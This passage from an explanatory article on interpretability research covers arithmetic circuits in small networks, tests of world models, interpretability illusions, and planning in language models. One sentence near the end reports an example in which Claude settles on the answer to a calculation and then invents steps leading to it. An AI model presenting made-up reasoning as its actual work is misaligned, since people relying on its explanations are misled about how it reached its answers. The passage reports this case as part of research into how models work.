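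cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

Finally, it compares the result with each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc*.

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. But on any one circle some wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies. No wrong answer scores close to 1 on all five.

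A formula with one adjustable weight for each of the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 candidate answers for each pair of inputs). Removing those frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These results are strong evidence for what the neurons compute together, but they don't explain how several hundred neurons, each with its own wavy pattern of activity, carry out the multiplications.

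### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network for *p* = 59 but held its attention constant, so that attention could not help to multiply the inputs. This network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. By the identities for adding two cosines or two sines, the average is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)].

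The part in square brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for different sums divide the circle like a pizza. The neurons then double the angle, which gives each answer the score

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that is the same for every candidate answer. The factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

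The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. Each circle applies the same formula to every pair, and the formula predicts where the circle will fail. Someone who tested the circles separately might still mistake them for unreliable heuristics that each fail in different places.

### Neurons as sample points

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running the network on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons do it. They found that most neurons respond to a single frequency, and that each has a phase φ, an angle that determines which inputs activate it most. The same phase, doubled, determines which answers the neuron promotes. Apart from the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, the neurons' total contribution approximates an integral:

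∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs once around the circle. An integral is the area under a curve, and a standard way to estimate it is to cut the area into thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where on the curve the rectangle stands, and the size of its weights determines how wide it is.

A made-up network with *p* = 5, one circle and five neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The phases are 72 degrees apart. Each neuron averages cos(72°*a* + φ) and cos(72°*b* + φ) and replaces a negative result with 0. It then adds that activation, multiplied by cos(72°*c* + 2φ), to the score of each answer *c*. For 0 + 1, only two neurons are active:

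| Neuron's phase | Activation | Score for 0 | For 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.20 |
| 288° | 0.65 | −0.53 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Total | | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

One neuron gives its highest score to 0 and the other to 2, but the correct answer, 1, has the highest total. These five neurons get all 25 sums right, even though in ten of them no active neuron gives its highest score to the right answer.

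An ablation would be misleading here, as with the ten neurons of the dial. Removing the neuron with phase 0° breaks seven of the 13 sums that contain a 0 or have 0 as their answer, and none of the other 12. This could suggest that the neuron specializes in zero, but its only special connection with zero is its place on the circle.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the integral requires. The phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 of those 100, so the textbook version of the account closely fits a minority of the networks. Most neurons also had a weaker response at twice their main frequency, which helps most when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. This second response has the same kind of formula as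 the main one, but looked at alone it might seem to be a special rule for difficult cases.

### Why the errors cancel

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why neurons that are individually wrong can be right together. If each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, its contribution to the score of answer *c* is proportional to

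cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer. It doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for all neurons with the same frequency. The other two terms vary between neurons and cancel out if the phases are evenly spread. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. In the networks they trained, with *p* = 23 and 512 neurons, the phases did spread out evenly and the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

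Even then, the total in the squared version has false peaks at the answers 2*a* and 2*b*, but they are only half as high as the peak at the right answer.

They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, although many neurons were now active on inputs where they had been inactive. If the neurons were independent rules, this change would probably have made them promote wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 3.6% with the cube, for which the theory predicts failure.

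The phases can even be random. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two random input phases, a ReLU network's probability of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron's preferred inputs are then arbitrary, and only the relation between its input and output weights matters.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza different algorithms?

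Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two algorithms differ only in their details and are both versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets someone find a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, each remainder leaves several candidates, but only the number 10 fits both.

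A prime *p* has no such divisors, so the networks use approximate groups of candidates. A neuron is active when the answer is in a set of numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle. Different frequencies arrange the numbers differently, and only the right answer is in the sets of all the active neurons.

McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. By their formula, when *p* = 59, five random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in the networks they trained also grew logarithmically with the modulus. In networks of up to four layers without attention, they could replace every neuron with simple fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy.

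Such an abstract template covers too much. For example, it also fits the bag of parity and remainder rules for last digits, which narrows down the candidates until one is left. The better argument for one algorithm is that the same short formula, with different frequencies and phases, generates all the neurons.

A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, including those in the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. A true Clock would give a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable, and the team says that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally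 in practice".

This conclusion concerns how the neurons receive the two numbers and does not contradict Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores. Yip and colleagues had found that the Clock formula fits the final scores of a supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula does (98% of the variation against 86%), because of the neurons' second frequencies. So researchers had described what is probably one family of solutions as two algorithms, partly because they measured different stages of it.

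### Two descriptions of the same shuffling network

Modular addition is the simplest case of a wider task, multiplication in a group. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another and can each be undone. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called *S*₅. Given two of these reorderings, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

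*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock to this task. In this account, the network uses a general algorithm that represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and looks for the reordering whose matrix matches the product.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way and found something more like a collection of rules. Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a set of reorderings that share some property, such as moving the first object to the fifth place. One type of neuron is active only when the result does not put a particular object in a particular place. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and together such neurons can rule out every answer but one. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of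 matrix multiplication, except for a one-number case that tracks whether a reordering is even or odd. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own account equally well.

They tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. Swapping the weights for the first and second inputs destroyed accuracy, as they expected, and reversing the signs of both left it intact. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value slightly improved the networks.

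Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described single neurons but had missed how the neurons fit together. A typical circuit for *S*₅ uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each reordering permutes these points. The circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of points, 25 in all. When the set is complete and the neurons share one further direction, their total depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, not on which two reorderings the network received. The rules that Stander and colleagues saw are real properties of the neurons, but the complete set treats all 14,400 inputs alike.

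### Grading an explanation by what it guarantees

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to show that their account was better than the earlier ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one takes less computation.

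For the shuffling networks, the method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate, for each input, the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must get all of these right.

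If Wu and colleagues' account is correct, the lead in step 2 is the same for every input, so one run of the idealised network is enough to check them all. This would not work for a collection of unrelated rules, because they could succeed on one input and fail on others. The guarantee is therefore more direct evidence of a single procedure than an ablation.

They trained 100 networks on *S*₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed that all the networks were essentially perfect. Using the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. In many of the failures, some pairs of points had no neuron or the neurons didn't share a direction. Among the 55% of networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset account guaranteed 0%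 for every network.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the coset account didn't specify, and they say some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Such bounds can be loose. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error in the neurons' approximation of the integral was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when the actual error was 3% to 5%.

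Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions would have supported a wrong explanation of this network.

### How far this carries over

These networks learn one task perfectly, and the task has a symmetry that makes a compact solution possible. Most of what a language model learns has no such structure. A language model also has to use the same neurons for many tasks, and it often gets arithmetic wrong. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a slightly more realistic case, a network trained on a richer arithmetic task. The activity of a neuron in that network closely matched the pattern that theory predicts for plain modular addition. So the circuit can be part of a larger computation, though this network was still trained only on arithmetic.

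Researchers also knew what to look for, because mathematicians had long since worked out the structure of these groups. Stander and colleagues list this among the advantages that nobody has with a real model. Even so, three teams described the shuffling networks in three different ways, and the best account still leaves about half of the networks unexplained. More recent work explains how training produces such structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron settles on a single frequency, with frequencies and phases spread evenly. In the networks studied in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), training adds the components of the solution one at a time, so a network whose training stops early could have only some of them.

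Compact proofs are not yet practical for language models. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound from one step to the next, which weakens the guarantee. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

Length of training may matter too. Nanda and colleagues found that their network built a general algorithm while it still had its memorised answers, which it lost only later, under a training penalty on large weights. If they had examined it halfway through, they would have found that it really contained both a lookup table and a general algorithm. A language model sees most sums far less often than this network saw its pairs, so parts of it may never get past that stage.

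## What speaks against blaming the tools?

Researchers who described neurons one at a time missed a procedure in the small arithmetic networks, but that doesn't mean every bag of heuristics hides an algorithm. Some evidence for heuristics comes from how networks behave, which researchers can observe without dividing the networks into parts. Interpretability tools can also make the opposite error and produce a tidy algorithm that the network doesn't use.

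### A street map that doesn't fit together

A network has a world model if it tracks the state of some system, such as a position on a map, and how each move changes that state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for one in transformers they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example named a start and a destination among 4,580 intersections, then listed the moves between them, such as north or east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

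For new pairs of intersections, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all its next moves were legal, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a seven-column version of Connect Four in which players drop discs until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

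The researchers therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The difference mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the moves with random legal ones. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes, while the one trained on random walks still produced valid routes almost every time.

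The researchers drew the map implied by that network's routes, and it needed streets that point in impossible directions or pass over other streets. For comparison, they took correct routes and mislabelled moves at random, as often as the network made mistakes. The map from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just random slips in following a correct map.

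In the Othello version of the test, a network trained on championship games did badly, but one trained on computer-generated games did well and almost always played legally, even after detours. OthelloGPT, which Lin and colleagues described as a bag of heuristics, also learned from generated games. If it works like the network that did well, a bag of heuristics can be complete enough to behave like a single model of the board, and a behavioural test can miss the heuristics.

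Language models available in early 2024 showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further statements depending on which set it was given. It scored only 0.21 for consistency. Those models are long out of date, so these scores are not evidence about the models of 2026.

### A different law of gravity for each sample

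In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task, and studied how it extrapolated from limited data. The task was to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this is

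*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already used masses and distances to predict orbits should learn this quickly. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities did well.

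Next, they fine-tuned the network on thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't contain the distance. When the predictions came from a method with access to the true state, the search found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for each task.

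The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. A formula search always returns a formula, and if no short one fits the predictions well, small differences between samples can determine which one it returns. It is clearer that the network predicted the wrong forces.

The same study fine-tuned networks that had learned to play Othello. After fine-tuning, a network that relies on the board should make the same predictions for any two series of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. The networks seemed to keep only as much of the position as the next move requires. That is a cruder world model than the full board, but a single general procedure could still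 update it.

### Failing one test leaves other algorithms open

Johannes Kepler could predict orbits before Newton explained gravity, because he had found that they are ellipses. A network might do the same. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) first traced part of the earlier failure to how the network received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances accurately, so it can't apply Newton's law accurately.

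Liu and colleagues then trained their own networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

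Liu and colleagues regard fitting an ellipse as curve-fitting, not as understanding the physics. But it is a general algorithm by the definition used here, because it works the same way for every orbit. So a network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have a general algorithm. Nobody has shown that the original network had this ellipse-fitting algorithm, and its blurred map makes a precise version unlikely.

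A general algorithm can also break down outside its training range. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types. Choosing the right closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks resembled a general method that people had already written for transformers. In that method, the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the current depth.

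The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets, as long as the nesting was no deeper than in training. With deeper nesting, accuracy fell to about 75%. Some of the mistakes came from attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow, as we would expect from a general method with an imprecise reading of the depth.

A drop in accuracy outside the training range therefore doesn't show that a network has only heuristics. Mistakes inside the range can be just as ambiguous. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong sums fits both weighted heuristics and a population code, and when Llama named the wrong month, it had often added correctly first.

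### Simplified copies of a network

Friedman and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when someone simplifies a network to understand it. They simplified the attention patterns in the second layer of their bracket networks, then compared each simplified copy's predictions with the original's.

One copy of the network kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that control attention. Four were enough for it to match nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets, but its predictions often differed on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. A second copy, with the vectors sorted into clusters, behaved similarly. Someone who studied either copy would think the original network is less general than it is, which is the mistake that critics of heuristic explanations have in mind.

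Another simplification had the opposite effect. Attention normally spreads over several positions, but the researchers made each position attend only to the one with the highest score. The simplified copy closely matched the original on new arrangements, but it was right slightly more often than the original when nesting was deeper. Its algorithm is cleaner than the network's, so someone who relied on it would overestimate the network's accuracy on deep nesting.

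The problem also occurs beyond brackets. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time in larger networks trained on Java code. One head appeared to copy names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, predictions of repeated words stayed the same in 75% of cases on Java, but in as few as 61% on programming languages that the network had not seen in training.

Accounts of arithmetic also risk being too tidy. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's neurons with fitted waves, the model lost some performance, perhaps partly because some of its computation doesn't follow their formula.

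### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers train a probe to find information in a network, but that information may have no effect on what the network does. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model could be given an extra neuron whose activation is 1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, with no connection to anything later in the model. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron would never change the model's output.

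Trained networks contain similar cases. A probe could usually read the current intersection from the taxi networks, although their routes implied no coherent map. Llama represents the months in a circle but doesn't seem to use that circle to add months. Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can't show which state a network uses if probes can read several different ones from its activations.

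Liu and colleagues' result on forces may be another case. Over a short interval, a planet's acceleration along each axis is roughly proportional to

(next position) − 2 × (current position) + (previous position).

If a network holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can find most of the information about the force in it, whether the network made the prediction with Newton's law or with a large table.

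*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only whether the part carries the information.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

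Interventions are meant to test whether a network uses the information. DAS, the method that Feucht and colleagues applied to months, uses an alignment map to translate the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. DAS normally limits this map to rotations, a simple kind of linear map.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the choice of map is unrestricted, some map will match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the task the network performs. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

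The table of 100 sums shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has one neuron for each pair of digits, and someone proposes that it works as a dial. To test this, they run 6 + 9 and 2 + 5, then copy the pointer's position after the first turn in 2 + 5 into 6 + 9. A dial would then add 9 to 2 and stop at 1.

A flexible enough map can translate the activity of the neuron for 6 + 9 into the digits 6 and 9. Replacing the 6 with 2 gives 2 and 9, which the map translates back into activity of the neuron for 2 + 9. The network then outputs 1, as the dial would, and the same swap works for every pair of sums. But the map separated and recombined the digits, while the network only looked up an answer.

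If each neuron writes directly to its answer, a linear map can't give the right last digit after a swap for every pair of sums, because the score of each answer would just be one contribution from the first sum plus a separate one from the second. For the same reason, a CLT feature that reads two digits separately can't respond to exactly the pairs that add up to 5.

Flexible maps also worked on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. In untrained Pythia models, swapping this variable produced the predicted name 100% of the time.

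The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, a map trained on sentences with certain names failed on sentences with other names. With linear maps, the match to a larger Pythia model improved roughly in step with the model's ability and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they have no formal reason to prefer linear maps.

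Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, and his colleagues connect the theorem to an older philosophical argument made famous by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If any mapping from physical states to the steps of a program counts, then almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and his colleagues accept that such a mapping is enough for a network to implement an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that it usually explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new circumstances. The map that failed on new names doesn't meet that standard.

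### A carry that the model can do without

Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed this with the carry in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64, the last digits add to 11, so column addition carries a 1. 18 + 11 has no carry. If a model uses a carry, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81.

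A made-up model with two relevant numbers in its activity shows how this test can go wrong. The first number is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second is normally 0, but setting it to 1 raises the answer by ten, and setting it to −1 lowers the answer by ten.

The activity is (1, 0) for 27 + 64 and (−1, 0) for 18 + 11. Suppose a researcher copies activity from the second sum into the first, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Their activity differs by (−2, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (−1, −1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), and the answer falls from 91 to 81. Copying from the first sum into the second raises that answer from 29 to 39, and copying between two sums that both have a carry changes nothing. The model passes every test for a carry variable, although it never uses one.

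Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found one in Llama-3.1-8B. The carry test did not work with rotations alone, so they also allowed an arbitrary linear transformation of two dimensions. With this small addition, copying the carry gave strong control over the tens digit. But when they removed both dimensions from the model's activity, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need the feature.

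They could also link the same carry information to changes other than ten, which no ordinary method of addition uses. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

Feucht and colleagues' account of the same Llama model is harder to dismiss as a product of the tools, because it also relies on experiments that moved sums between tasks and removed neurons.

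### Where the burden of proof lies

With a flexible enough map, one can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, so saying that an algorithm might be hidden is not a good reply to a report of heuristics. Someone who thinks a tool has split up an algorithm should name the algorithm and show that it correctly predicts something the heuristics don't, using inputs or interventions that were not used to find it. Feucht and colleagues have partly done this for addition. The OthelloGPT neuron for A4, which makes errors and doesn't apply to equivalent squares, still has no such explanation.

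Researchers who claim that nothing unites the heuristics they found also need evidence that couldn't be explained by an imprecise general algorithm. Showing that particular rules exist and affect the answer isn't enough, however many they find, because a shorter description might still cover them all. They can reasonably report that they searched and found many rules but no common procedure. The taxi routes come close to showing that no such procedure exists, because the comparison with randomly mislabelled moves rules out one kind of imprecision, but a network that consistently misread its position might also produce an impossible map.

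## Would a shared planning mechanism be visible to these tools?

A tool might have split a general planner into what look like separate heuristics. Such a planner would choose a goal, keep it available, and favour steps that lead to it, whatever the goal is.

Suppose a language model writes the second lines of couplets in this way and can aim for any of a thousand rhyming words. A CLT would probably have a separate feature for each word, because the model aims for only one or two at a time. Each feature would have its own small circuit. The "rabbit" feature might promote "like a", while the "night" feature might promote "in the". The thousand attribution graphs would have few features in common, so they would look like a thousand separate rules.

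Part of this picture would be correct, because any planner has to store which words lead up to "rabbit", and that information is useless for "night". A general planner would hold each goal and retrieve it later in the same way. In a transformer, this retrieval requires attention, because the model selects the goal at one position in the text and uses it at others. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show the goal-specific part of any planner but leave out much of the shared part.

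Comparing many graphs by hand is also slow. According to Birardi and Paulo, the graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced person needs about two hours to read it. At that rate, reading one graph for each of a thousand goals would take one person about a year of full-time work.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. When they asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

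Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team had expected the model to improvise and settle on a rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a differently structured line that ended in "habit". Changing these features had an effect only when the team did it at the line break.

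So on this prompt, the model picks a word in advance and writes towards it. Another experiment bears on whether it uses a shared mechanism to do this. The team took a feature for "green" from one poem and a feature for "rabbit" from another, and injected them into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Later parts of the model can evidently use a goal taken from a different poem, much as Llama could use a sum copied from a different task.

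But the model may not have worked back very far from these goals. In three of the four published examples for "green", the line ends in "and green", as in "vibrant and green", and a stock phrase like this fits almost any poem.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the CLT had missed the features in the other half or the model hadn't planned.

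### Two conditions for planning

It is easy to mistake predictable text for planned text. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can read future numbers from its activations, although the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore require a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
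- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce earlier text that prepares for the word or concept.

For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "The capital of Texas", and this may cause it to output "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, because the model would have output "is" whatever the capital was called.

The study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to say "an" before "accountant", but "a" before most other words. All five usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

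Using transcoders, the researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made the models much better at it, even the 4B and 8B models, which had often failed. Boosting random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features constant, so the "accountant" features seem to work largely through separate features that promote "a" or "an". If those article features are the same for every noun, as their labels suggest, part of the mechanism is shared across goals within this task.

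In couplets, by contrast, the largest model's circuits showed little planning at the start of the second line, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to rhyme with. This is a good example of a shared operation that tools can find, because the sound differs from poem to poem but the model retrieves it the same way each time. The researchers found it by comparing many graphs and testing what controls attention.

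The researchers then replaced one rhyme sound with another at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the new words leading up to the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. When the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the new ones.

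Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one unified mechanism. They argue that a model learns to plan where planning most improves its predictions, so it may plan for articles but not for couplets. Successful circuits often had the same layout, in which features for a planned word activate features that prepare for it. However, two circuits can have the same layout without sharing any parts.

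The difference between tasks is some evidence for their view, and the models' errors in choosing articles don't depend on any transcoder. But a single planner could also succeed when the goal is one word away and fail when it is eight words away, because it has to keep the goal available for longer in the second case.

### The same ability in smaller models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion without using sparse features. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for "pain", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes at all.

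The test for backward planning gave the models second lines they had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked them to fill in the final word again. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen's test kept steering the model towards the rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the preceding words. This may explain part of the disagreement.

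Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism", by which they mean that it occurs in every model they tested. They calculated a separate steering direction for each pair of rhymes or answers, so their results don't show whether one mechanism uses all these directions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the formation of planning sites depends on a model's size and architecture, which suggests that the location of planning information isn't universal.

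In one example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the Claude research, Claude settles on the answer to a calculation first and then invents steps that lead to it. A reader of the post suggested that this might be a special case of the planning seen in rhymes. None of these studies tested that idea by moving a goal from one task to the other.

### Reading a planner from its weights

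Researchers have looked for the planning procedure itself in networks trained on games. One such game is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps an internal grid of activity that matches the board.

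The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Each probe used only the network's activity at that square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network began forming a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

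To test whether the network follows these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the network's activity to make it take the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels for the player's route and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Directions from untrained probes worked in at most 34% of levels.

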